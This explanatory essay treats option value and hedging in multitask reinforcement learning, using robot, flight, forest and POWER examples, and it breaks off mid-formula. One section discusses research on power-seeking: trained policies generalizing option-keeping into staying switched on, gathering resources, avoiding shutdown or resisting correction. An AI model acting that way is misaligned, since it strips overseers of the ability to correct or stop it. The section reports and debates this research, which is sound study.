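# Uncertainty about the current task as a reason to keep options open in multitask training

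## One policy trained on many tasks

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high scores more likely. In multitask reinforcement learning, developers train one system on many tasks, each with its own reward function. Simulated robot arms learn to open drawers and push coffee mugs this way, and language models learn to write code and operate software. Such a system may sometimes be unable to tell which task it faces. It can then do better, on average, by putting off a choice that would suit one task and spoil another. Whether it learns to do so in training depends on what it can observe, what it can still find out, and how hard a wrong choice is to undo.

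A warehouse robot might be trained to carry out orders such as carrying a crate to a packing bench, stacking pallets by the loading door, or clearing an aisle. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot has observed into its next action. An *episode* is one attempt at one order, from the starting position until time runs out. *Reward* is the score, perhaps one point when the crate lands on the right bench. A *task* is a reward function together with the setting in which it applies, and the *task distribution* gives the probability of each task coming up during training. If seven in ten orders are to carry a crate, that task has probability 0.7.

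Researchers differ over how much may change from one task to the next. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, a rebuilt benchmark of 50 simulated jobs for one robot arm, let tasks differ in their physics and starting positions as well as their rewards. In *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), the tasks differ only in their reward function. This narrower definition suits the warehouse, where the building and the motors stay the same and only the order changes. It also separates uncertainty about what counts as success from uncertainty about how the world works.

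### The average that training raises

Write J_i for the return that a policy can expect on task i: the reward it collects over an episode, averaged over chance events, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The discount matters more than it may seem. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game whose reward is one at the finish and zero everywhere else, so that only the discount gives the driver a reason to hurry. The multitask objective averages these returns, weighting each by the probability p(i) of its task:

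J = Σ p(i) J_i

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, 2026) gives the standard version for k equally important tasks, where each p(i) is 1/k.

Training raises J in small steps. The policy plays through a batch of episodes from different tasks. For each adjustable number in the network, the algorithm estimates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average, and shifts the number accordingly. This procedure is called gradient ascent. The combined update does not depend on which task a gain came from. If slowing down at corners prevents spills on every order, episodes from every task push the network the same way, and the behavior strengthens quickly. If turning left at the first junction helps with crates but hurts with pallets, the pushes partly cancel.

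Researchers call this cancelling *gradient conflict*, and it is easy to confuse with uncertainty about the task. Corrado and colleagues give their policies the name of the task with every observation, but conflict can still arise because all the tasks share one network. Mediocre results on a mixture of tasks therefore don't prove that a policy is hedging between them.

A policy can average 90 percent success across ten tasks and still fail one of them every time. Corrado and colleagues address this by training more on the tasks where the policy falls furthest short of a target return. A task with large rewards also weighs heavily in a plain average, even if it rarely comes up. In an older version of Meta-World, the reward for picking up and placing an object reached about 1,200; in the newer version, the maximum is 10. McLean and colleagues compared the two versions and found that every multitask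 method they tested did better with the newer rewards, whose scales are similar across tasks. One method, PaCo, went from 26.2 to 73.6 percent success on a set of ten tasks. Whether a behavior raises the average return therefore depends partly on the task probabilities and reward scales that developers chose.

### What a policy can observe about its task

*Task identity* is a label, goal or instruction that specifies which task's reward counts. A *told policy* receives it at the start of the episode. An *untold policy* does not, but it may receive task identity later or pick up clues along the way.

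| What the policy observes | In the warehouse | Typical training set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Identity at the start | The order is on the screen before the robot moves | Task labels, goal inputs, written instructions |
| Identity later | The order arrives when the robot reaches a junction | A cue at some place or time within the episode |
| Clues from rewards | No order, but a point registers when a crate lands on the right bench | Meta-reinforcement learning with hidden tasks |
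| Nothing | No order, and no score that the robot can see | One policy for all tasks, with neither label nor feedback |

Newcomers often miss the difference between the last two rows. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the policy doesn't receive the reward during an episode unless the developers include it as an input.

The simplest label is a *one-hot* code, a row of zeros with a single one whose position identifies the task. A goal input carries more detail, such as the coordinates where an object should end up. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) represents the task more generally, as a list of numbers that accompanies every observation. Language models usually get their tasks in words. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one language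 model across many agent tasks and makes a task identifier or other context optional. Words are less precise than a code. "Deal with the returns shelf" could mean sorting the goods or throwing them out, so such an *underspecified instruction* only partly identifies the policy's task.

Meta-reinforcement learning deliberately withholds the task's identity, because it aims to produce a policy that adapts quickly to a new task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the identity as a hidden part of the world's state. The policy observes the visible state, its own last action and the last reward, and it may get several episodes on the same task, which together make up a trial. Developers decide whether the early episodes of a trial count toward the objective. If they don't, the policy can take risks to explore without lowering its score, but if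 every episode counts, exploration has to gain at least as much reward as it loses.

In principle, the best policy under these rules acts on the visible state and on the probability of each task given everything observed so far. In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) derive those probabilities from Bayes' rule, starting with the task distribution and multiplying each task's probability by the probability of each observed step under that task. One of their test problems is a simulated running robot that has to work out a hidden target speed from the rewards it gets for running faster or slower.

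Even within one benchmark, the amount of information a policy gets about its current task can vary. McLean and colleagues give multitask agents both a label and the goal location, and withhold both from meta-learning agents. *METTA* (2026) hides the goal coordinates when all the episodes come from one family of tasks, such as pushing. When there are ten or 45 families, it shows the coordinates, but the policy still has to work out the family and therefore what to do at that location.

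A policy with no information about the current task cannot fit its behavior to that task. The best it can do is maximize the *mean reward*, the average of the possible reward functions weighted by how likely each task is.

### Hedging and its three forms

*Hedging* means giving up some reward on the most likely task to do better across the others. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study an agent that is unsure of its reward function but can learn more about it. The agent has to balance earning reward now, learning about the true reward, and preserving its ability to pursue that reward later. Each of these concerns can lead to a different form of hedging.

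A *compromise* is an action that scores fairly well on several possible tasks, taken without waiting to learn more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine a software assistant that books a flight for Alice, who asks for the shortest flight but has usually chosen cheap ones. One flight takes nine hours and costs $1, another takes one hour and costs $9, and a third takes two hours and costs $6. One candidate reward function weights an hour nine times as heavily as a dollar, and the other reverses the weights. Suppose Alice is more likely to want speed. Booking the two-hour flight instead of the one-hour flight loses 6 points if she wants speed (a penalty of 24 instead of 18), but gains 26 points if she would rather save money (56 instead of 82).

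*Keeping options open* means avoiding or delaying a choice that is hard to undo, so that the policy can still make it later. Suppose the warehouse robot has to empty a shelf but has not yet received instructions on whether the boxes go to customers or to recycling. It can stack them by the door instead of putting them in the crusher. The *option value* is the extra expected reward from being able to choose later, with more information, rather than now.

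Developers can also build this caution in by hand. Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculate how much each action would reduce the agent's prospects compared with doing nothing, averaged over the reward functions that might be the true one. They subtract a multiple of that loss when the agent picks its next action, so the agent may begin a drastic plan and pause only at the step that would destroy options. The standard multitask objective contains no such penalty, so caution can emerge from ordinary training only if it raises J or is a side effect of something else that does.

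*Gathering information* means acting, or asking, to find out which task counts. The robot in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) starts with a library of reward functions from earlier tasks and keeps a probability for each. When the expected value of a question is high enough, it asks a person to choose between two possible actions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) refines the method by aiming questions at the gaps that earlier teaching left in the reward. An agent can also gather information by observing. In one maze that Hwang and colleagues use, the agent must first step away from the goal to read a cue showing which way to turn at the far end. A policy that reads and remembers the cue can achieve an expected return of 1.0, compared with 0.5 for the best policy without memory.

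Uncertainty about the task is enough for a policy to compromise. To gather information, the policy also needs something to discover and time to use it. Keeping options open has the most requirements: the policy must be unsure of its task, be able to learn more before it has to choose, and face a choice that is hard to undo. If the robot will never hear where the boxes should go, it gains nothing by sparing them for later. Waiting also has a downside. Krasheninnikov and colleagues remark that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake.

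### How a useful behavior could become a habit

People would often ask a machine that is unsure what they want to keep its options open. The worry in AI safety is that training might make this a general habit. If keeping options open raises reward on many tasks, episodes from all of those tasks push the network toward it. The policy may then learn to do it even without the conditions under which it raised reward. It could carry the habit into new settings, where keeping options open could include staying switched on or holding on to money and access.

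Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, make a related argument about resources. Their rule of thumb is that policies are likelier to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, adds curiosity and an aversion to repetition as candidate goals, and describes an experiment in which a habit persisted after it stopped being useful. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese always lay toward the top right. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. This result from one small network leaves open whether a habit of keeping options open would generalize in the same way. Kokotajlo also raises the good objection that the goals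 developers intend correlate with reward too, so it is unclear why policies would learn other goals instead. Three forecasters in the same piece gave 50, 80 and 50 percent chances that stand-in goals of some kind, including these broadly useful ones, would feature prominently in an imagined advanced system.

Keeping options open can also be optimal without any uncertainty about the task. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents a simplified form of its theorem, which compares two actions that lead to separate regions. If the first region offers at least the options of the second, the first action tends to be optimal, meaning that it is optimal under most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Each optimal policy is the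 best one for a particular reward function, so the theorem describes how often an action is optimal across reward functions, not how a single policy acts when it is uncertain which one applies.

Researchers disagree about how well this predicts the behavior of real systems. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about an agent with one particular set of values from a count over reshuffled rewards. Thorstad also argues that an agent can find options useful without pursuing them by any means, just as someone with many uses for money may still refuse to rob a bank. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add training to the theory by assuming that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when a new situation offers the choice.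 *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) contains a proof that many of an agent's options cannot be ranked by power. This limits the use of power for prediction, though less so when near-absolute power is attainable.

If a policy keeps options open because it is unsure of its task, a clear instruction at the start removes that reason, and the behavior would persist only as a habit that no longer depends on it. A clear instruction changes nothing if the task itself favors keeping options open. To tell these cases apart in a trained system, we first need to know when keeping options open helps, and by how much.

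## When keeping a choice open is worth its cost

In the flight-booking example, suppose the software assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to want speed or to want to save money. The fastest and cheapest flights then each have an average penalty of 50 points. The two-hour compromise averages 40, so it is the best choice if the assistant must book without knowing what she wants. If Alice explains first, the assistant can choose the flight that suits her, and the penalty is 18 whichever she prefers. Hearing from her before booking therefore reduces the average penalty by 22 points.

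The same comparison works for any set of tasks. Write R_i(a) for the reward that action a earns on task i, and p(i) for the probability of that task. A policy that must choose before it learns the task can do no better than the action with the highest average reward:

max E = max_a Σ p(i) R_i(a)

A policy that chooses afterwards can take the best action for whichever task it has, so it earns the average of the best rewards:

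E[max] = Σ p(i) max_a R_i(a)

E[max], the average reward from taking the best action on each task, is never smaller than max E, the highest average reward from taking the same action on every task. On each task, the best action earns at least as much as any other, so choosing it each time also earns at least as much on average as any single action. The two quantities are equal only when one action is best on every task that can come up.

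The gap between them is the option value for a policy that is certain to learn its task in time. In most settings, the policy may never learn its task, and waiting to find out has a drawback.

### Two rooms and a locking door

A robot with a parcel stands in a hall and must enter room A or room B. The door locks behind it. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the room matches its hidden task and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of the likelier task. If the robot enters that task's room now, its expected reward is p.

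The robot can also wait once, at a cost of c. With probability q, an announcement then names the task, and the robot enters the right room and collects 1. Otherwise it hears nothing, falls back on its best guess and earns p. (Silence is equally likely on both tasks, so it gives nothing away.) The expected reward from waiting is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × p − c = p + q(1 − p) − c

Entering now earns p, so waiting pays when

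q(1 − p) > c

The left side is the probability that the robot would have guessed wrong and the announcement arrives to correct it. The results for p = 0.5 and c = 0.1 are as follows.

| Chance of an announcement (q) | Enter now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

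At q = 0.5, waiting changes which room the robot enters in only a quarter of episodes. Suppose its default guess is room A. Waiting then lowers the reward on task A from 1 to 0.9 but raises the reward on task B from 0 to an average of 0.4, so the average over both tasks rises by 0.15. Multitask training optimizes this average, so it favors waiting here, provided the policy tries waiting often enough for the algorithm to detect the gain.

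The case for waiting weakens as the robot becomes surer of its task. At p = 0.7, the announcement has to be more than one-third likely to make up for the same 0.1 loss. At p = 0.9, waiting only breaks even if the announcement is certain, and at p = 1 the robot loses 0.1 and learns nothing new. A clear instruction at the start weakens the case for waiting by raising p, while having more tasks to choose among usually strengthens it by lowering p. With ten rooms and ten equally likely tasks, the best guess is right only a tenth of the time, and waiting is worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.11.

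Now add a compromise. The robot can leave the parcel on a table in the hall, which ends the episode and scores h on either task. Acting without information now earns p or h, whichever is larger, and the robot can still fall back on that after a silent wait. Waiting pays when

q(1 − max(p, h)) > c

With even odds, a table worth 0.8 and a 50% chance of an announcement, the left side is 0.1. This equals the cost, so the gain of 0.15 from waiting disappears. A policy that never waits may therefore have a good compromise available.

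The benefit of waiting also depends on the lock. Suppose the door stays open, and a robot in the wrong room can still hear the announcement and cross over, which reduces its reward by r, between 0 and 1. Entering now then earns p + q(1 − p)(1 − r) on average, because the robot can correct some wrong guesses. Without the table, waiting is better when q(1 − p)r > c. With even odds and a certain announcement, a wait that reduces the reward by 0.1 is no longer better than entering now once r falls to 0.2.

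These formulas show the three requirements for keeping options open. Waiting doesn't help if p = 1, because there is no wrong guess to correct, if q = 0, because no announcement will come, or if r = 0, because the robot can enter at once and switch later without loss. The tasks must also call for different actions. If room A gave a reward of 1 on both tasks, the robot could enter it without knowing which task it had. Even when all these conditions hold, waiting is worthwhile only if the robot gains more than it loses by waiting. The robot in this example has one chance to hear the announcement; with repeated chances, it would have to decide each time whether to keep waiting.

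### The economics of preserving a forest

Economists encountered this problem in decisions about land. A flooded valley or a cleared forest may never recover, and nobody knows exactly what it would have been worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in certain important cases, lower the net benefit of the activity that causes them, so an efficient policy would restrict that activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a planned highway around Paris that threatened public forests, and named a closely related result the "irreversibility effect".

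Fisher later set out the argument in a simple form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. Preserving it leaves both choices open, and by the start of the second period the planner knows what each is worth. The value of preserving now should therefore include the expected value of the better second-period choice, E[max]. An analyst who replaces the uncertain benefits with their averages uses the larger of the two expected values, max E, and so undervalues preservation. Fisher remarked that generations of analysts, himself included, had made this mistake.

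Arrow and Fisher called the difference *quasi-option value*. They added "quasi" because economists already used "option value" for a quantity that depends on people's aversion to risk and can be negative. Quasi-option value is never negative, and it applies even to a decision maker who cares only about averages. This makes it the relevant concept for multitask training, whose standard objective is a plain average of returns.

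*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be preserved or converted to farmland. Leaving the forest standing now and preserving it later gives a total benefit of 320 if its ecological value turns out to be high and 60 if it turns out to be low. Leaving it standing now and converting it later gives 140 in both cases. If we assume even odds for simplicity, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to learn the ecological value and then choosing the better use is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140, so the quasi-option value is the difference of 40.

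The planner should clear the forest now only if that would bring more than 230, the value of waiting. If clearing it now would bring 200, an analyst who compared that with 190 would wrongly choose to clear. If it would bring 250, the planner should go ahead, even though the quasi-option value is still 40. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, after the economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. They replied that Freeman had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Ignoring future information always biases the comparison toward irreversible action, but correcting that bias doesn't always change the decision.

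A second definition of option value, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, has also been confused with quasi-option value. It is the best result available to someone who can wait and learn, minus the best result for someone who must act now or never. In the two-room example, with even odds, q = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the quasi-option value is q(1 − p), or 0.25. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.15, because it subtracts the cost of waiting. At q = 0.1 the quasi-option value is still positive, at 0.05, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because the robot does better by entering at once. Fisher had argued that the two concepts were equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that they generally differ. Quasi-option value measures the gain from learning once the decision maker has postponed, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures what postponing adds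 when learning is possible. For the robot, the two would be equal if c were zero.

Estimates of how much this matters in practice vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica that found quasi-option value much less important than getting the ordinary valuations right. Another study surveyed only 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation they implicitly wanted for committing now, rather than taking another year to learn, was more than 75 percent of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. There is also some evidence for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, varied how much information their subjects could expect before a later choice, and the results strongly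 supported the prediction.

Few real choices are both all-or-nothing and permanent. A cleared forest may grow back in a different form, and a developer may clear only half of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when a planner can choose any level of development. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids sinking money into controls that may prove unnecessary but also allows irreversible warming. Similarly, a robot that waits in the hall until its delivery deadline passes loses the option of delivering on time.

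### What information is worth

The robot should give up at most 1 − p for an announcement that is certain to come, and at most q(1 − p) for one that comes with probability q. Decision theorists call this limit the *value of information*. A less reliable clue is worth less, and it is worth nothing if it can't change the robot's choice. Suppose that p = 0.7 in favor of room A, and that a sign in the hall points to the right room 60 percent of the time. Even when the sign points to B, the probability that A is the right room is about 0.61. The robot will enter A either way, so looking at the sign is worth nothing. If the sign were right 80 percent of the time, the robot should follow it, and its chance of success would rise from 0.7 to 0.8.

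The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected utility never lowers its expected utility by gathering free evidence before it acts. The proof uses the same inequality between E[max] and max E. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an article that Hosiasson published in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

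Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is false in general, and points to the proof's assumptions. One standard assumption is that looking at the evidence does not itself affect how well any action turns out. If a thief follows every robot that stops to read the sign, reading it lowers the chance of a successful delivery, and the robot may do better not to read it. The agent must also be able to use what it learns, which a policy without memory often cannot do.

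So far, the information has arrived whether or not the robot commits. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where only the irreversible action produces the information. In their example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, which strengthens the case for some development now. They argue that many environmental decisions are different. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

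The distinction also applies to trained policies. A robot that can read its order on a screen in the hall has a reason to wait before choosing a delivery. If it can learn its task only by making a delivery and seeing whether it scores a point, it learns nothing by waiting. A trial delivery may then be sensible, particularly if the task will stay the same in later episodes.

### Uncertain tastes and an uncertain world

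In the forest example, the planner knows the goal, to get the most benefit from the land, but lacks facts about the forest. A policy with a hidden task may instead have full information about the building but not about which outcome counts as success. The closest economic parallel is a person who doesn't know what they will want.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose among menus when they will pick a single item later. Someone booking a restaurant for next week might prefer a place that serves both fish and chicken to a place that serves only one of them. If they already knew they would order fish, the chicken would add nothing. Under Kreps's theorem, which assumes that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains, a person chooses as if uncertain about their own future tastes. They value a menu by what its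 best item would be worth under each possible taste, combined across tastes, which is E[max] again with tastes in place of tasks.

The theorem is an "as if" claim about a pattern of choices, which a person could show without consciously entertaining any doubts. The choices also don't determine which future tastes the person has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained uniqueness results that were impossible in Kreps's model, but they needed a richer set of choices. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a dieter who would rather eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake. For a policy that simply maximizes expected reward, an additional option can't reduce E[max], though a real network may use the option badly.

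Anyone who sees a trained system keep its options open faces a similar difficulty, made worse because uncertainty about the world can produce the same behavior as uncertainty about the task. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes firms that delay spending while they wait for news about prices, costs and market conditions, even though they may have no doubt that they want to make money.

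Fisher gives a formula for a factory that makes one widget per period forever. Suppose the factory costs $80 to build and a widget sells for $10 today. From next year the price will be either $15 or $5 forever, with equal probability, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. Building now has an expected net value of $30. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of about $38.60, discounted to today. The firm gives up a year of sales to avoid owning a factory that would never earn back its cost. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain. The robot in the hall should apply the same rule when it compares c with q(1 − p).

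Suppose, finally, that the robot knows its task is to bring the parcel to a nurse, but doesn't know whether the nurse is in room A or room B. Someone may call out from one of the rooms. The probabilities, the cost and the condition for waiting are the same as before. Telling the robot where the nurse is would send it straight to the right room, but telling it its task again would change nothing. An observer who sees only the pause in the hall can't tell whether the robot is unsure of its task or of the nurse's location.

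## A hidden task that is announced later

The robot in the two-room example had one chance to hear its task. In practice, the announcement might come at any moment, and the robot could earn reward while it waits. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out the best behavior for an agent in this position. They were studying side effects, such as furniture a robot breaks while crossing a room because its reward function covers only the crossing. If the robot's true reward function will become clear later, the robot should avoid damage that might matter then.

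### The delayed specification game

The paper describes a game between a person and an assistant. A reward function is drawn at random from a known distribution, D. Only the person sees it, though both can see everything else about the world. At a random step, t, the person announces the whole reward function. Until then the assistant gets no clues about it, not even the rewards it is earning, and its actions can't change when the announcement comes.

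Once the assistant knows the reward function, it should follow the best policy for it. Deciding how to act before then is harder. Turner and colleagues call the assistant's rule for those early steps its *prefix policy*. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a passenger, who may drive somewhere close to many likely customers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

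Multitask training can have the same structure as the game. Suppose developers draw a task for each episode but reveal it only partway through. D is then the task distribution, and the assistant's expected reward is the average return J that training increases. The best prefix policy in the game therefore also scores highest in training.

### POWER

The assistant needs to be somewhere useful when the announcement comes. *POWER* measures how useful a state is for a whole distribution of reward functions. Write V*_R(s) for the return that an agent starting in state s would get by acting optimally for reward function R, and γ for the discount, so that a reward i steps away counts for γ^i of its face value. The definition, from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, is

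POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

where E averages over reward functions drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state has its own reward, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end can only get that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. With n such states to choose from, each at most one step away, its POWER is n/(n + 1), so a second option adds 1/6 and a tenth adds less than 0.01.

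POWER depends on the reward functions in D. If all of them rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Similarly, a policy trained only on deliveries gains nothing by preserving its ability to paint walls.

Moves that are easy to undo hardly affect POWER. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the difference is at most 0.05. This generalizes the example of the unlocked door, where the robot had little reason to wait.

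### How the expected return splits

The main theorem divides the assistant's expected return into a part from before the announcement and a part from after it. Write R̄(s) for the mean reward in state s and s_i for the state at step i. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ, so that one point per step forever adds up to 1, gives

expected return = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^i R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t)]

where the sum runs from step 0 to step t.

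The proof splits the assistant's expected return at step t, when the reward function is announced. Before then, the assistant's behavior can't depend on which reward function is the true one, so on average it collects the mean reward of each state it visits. From step t onward it acts optimally, so on average it collects E[V*_R(s_t)], discounted by γ^t. This expectation is the mean reward at s_t, which joins the sum of earlier mean rewards, plus the expected value of all later rewards, which is POWER multiplied by γ/(1 − γ).

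In the two-room example, suppose the right room gives one point for each step the robot spends there, while the wrong room and the hall give nothing. The tasks are equally likely and the doors lock. Each room then has a mean reward of 1/2 and a POWER of 1/2. The hall has a mean reward of 0 but a POWER of 1, because a robot that is still there when its task is announced can go to the right room. With γ = 0.95 and an announcement at step 10, the two parts are as follows.

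| Behavior before the announcement | Mean-reward part | POWER part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a room at once | 0.191 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

If the announcement comes at step 20 instead, waiting brings only 0.341, while entering at once still brings 0.475.

If every state has the same mean reward, as when D draws each state's reward independently from the same range, the best prefix policy depends only on POWER. It depends only on mean reward if every state has the same POWER. As γ approaches 1, the steps before the announcement become a negligible share of the total return, so the best policy considers only the assistant's POWER when the announcement comes.

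### The same chance at every step

The best prefix policy is simpler if the announcement has the same chance of arriving at every step. The paper calls this chance p; writing it as ρ keeps it apart from p, the probability of the likelier task. The best prefix policy is then the best policy for an ordinary problem with no hidden task, in which the reward for being in state s is

R′(s) = (1 − ρ) R̄(s) + ρ E[V*_R(s)]

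and the discount is (1 − ρ)γ. The second term is the average optimal value of the state: what the agent can expect from there if it learns its task and acts on it perfectly. The discount falls because an announcement ends the period in which the prefix policy applies.

This makes the best behavior much easier to compute, since problems with hidden information are generally far harder to solve than problems without it. It also means the agent doesn't have to keep track of time. It learns nothing from ten silent steps about how much longer it will have to wait, so its best action depends only on its current state, and even a network without memory could represent such a policy. If the announcement always came at step 10, the network would need some way to count.

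In the rooms example, with γ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.1, R′ is 1.9 for the hall and 1.45 for a room, so the robot should wait in the hall. If ρ is 0.05 instead, R′ is 0.95 for the hall and 0.975 for a room, so the robot should enter a room.

As ρ falls to zero, the discount returns to γ and R′ becomes the mean reward, which is all an agent can maximize if it will never hear its task. At the other extreme, if the person announces the task before the agent's first action, the agent never uses its prefix policy, so all prefix policies are equally good. Between the extremes, a higher ρ makes options more important relative to immediate reward, but the agent has to preserve them for less time.

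The result can also be written as a penalty. The agent collects the mean reward and loses ρ/(1 − ρ) times the amount by which its average optimal value falls short of what a default behavior, such as doing nothing, would have left it with. If it ends up better off than the default, the penalty becomes a bonus. The weight ρ/(1 − ρ) goes to zero as the chance of an announcement goes to zero. It is 1 when ρ = 0.5, about 0.11 when ρ = 0.1 and about 0.01 when ρ = 0.01. Turner (2022), in the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, mistakenly says that the weight goes to infinity in this limit, which would make an agent more cautious when it expects correction later. Agents that expect a later announcement should put less weight on their options, because the weight must go to zero in the limit of no announcement.

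### How long to wait in the hall

Now count a whole stay in the right room as one point, as in the original example, and let the discount be the only cost of waiting. Write W for the value of waiting until the announcement comes. After one step, the robot has either heard its task, with probability ρ, or is back where it started:

W = γ[ρ + (1 − ρ)W], so W = γρ/(1 − γ(1 − ρ))

A guess at even odds is worth 0.5. Waiting is better when ρ > (1 − γ)/γ, a threshold of about 0.053 at γ = 0.95.

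| Chance of an announcement per step (ρ) | Average wait in steps | Value of waiting (W) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.16 | Guess |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.49 | Guess |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.66 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.79 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 | Wait |

The robot never gains by waiting for a while and then guessing, because if waiting was the better choice at the first step, it is still the better choice after any number of steps without an announcement. At the threshold, the average wait is 19 steps. If the robot knew exactly when the announcement would come, it should wait only if the announcement was at most 13 steps away. Random timing is better for the robot because an early announcement gains more than an equally late one loses.

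As in the one-chance version, a better guess weakens the case for waiting. The threshold for ρ rises to about 0.12 if one task has probability 0.7, to about 0.47 at 0.9, and to 1 at 0.95.

The calculation assumes that the robot acts perfectly once it knows its task, which a network in training may not do. If it goes to the right room after only 60 percent of announcements, waiting is worth 0.6 × W, and the threshold rises from 0.053 to about 0.26. A policy that can barely follow announcements early in training therefore gains little from waiting for one, and its incentive to keep options open grows as it learns to follow them.

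The theorem identifies the best prefix policy but does not show that training will find it. Turner and colleagues caution that it can be misleading to think of a reward function as the agent's goal, since in many algorithms reward reinforces whatever computation led to it. They also warn that an agent with more POWER may be harder to correct, because it might prevent people from correcting it or wander so far away that they can't easily reach it. This can't happen in the game, because the announcement always arrives on schedule.

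People seem to make a similar calculation when they reach for something. In Wong and Haith's *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* (2017), participants saw two possible targets 20 cm away and learned which was the real one only after their hand had moved about 4 cm. Aiming between the targets hits neither, but it leaves both within reach. When the hand was moving slowly, this approach succeeded 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.3 percent for aiming straight at one target, and participants chose it in 75.6 percent of reaches. At higher speeds, which left little time to change course, it succeeded 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.7 percent for a direct reach, and participants chose it in 15.7 percent of reaches. This shift with speed is evidence against an older theory that people aim between targets because the brain accidentally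 blends two movement plans. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer's *Hedging Your Bets* (2015) had found that people also aimed between targets less often when the targets were far apart or a virtual barrier stood between them. However, several of Wong and Haith's participants never aimed between the targets at any speed.

### Rewarding an agent for future tasks

Researchers have also built the incentive to keep options open directly into the reward function. In these methods the agent knows its current task, but may get another one later in the same environment. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vase in a robot's path. If the robot breaks the vase, it cannot carry out a later request to put flowers in it.

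Their method adds a bonus to the ordinary reward at each step:

bonus(s) = β(1 − γ) Σ F(i) V*_i(s)

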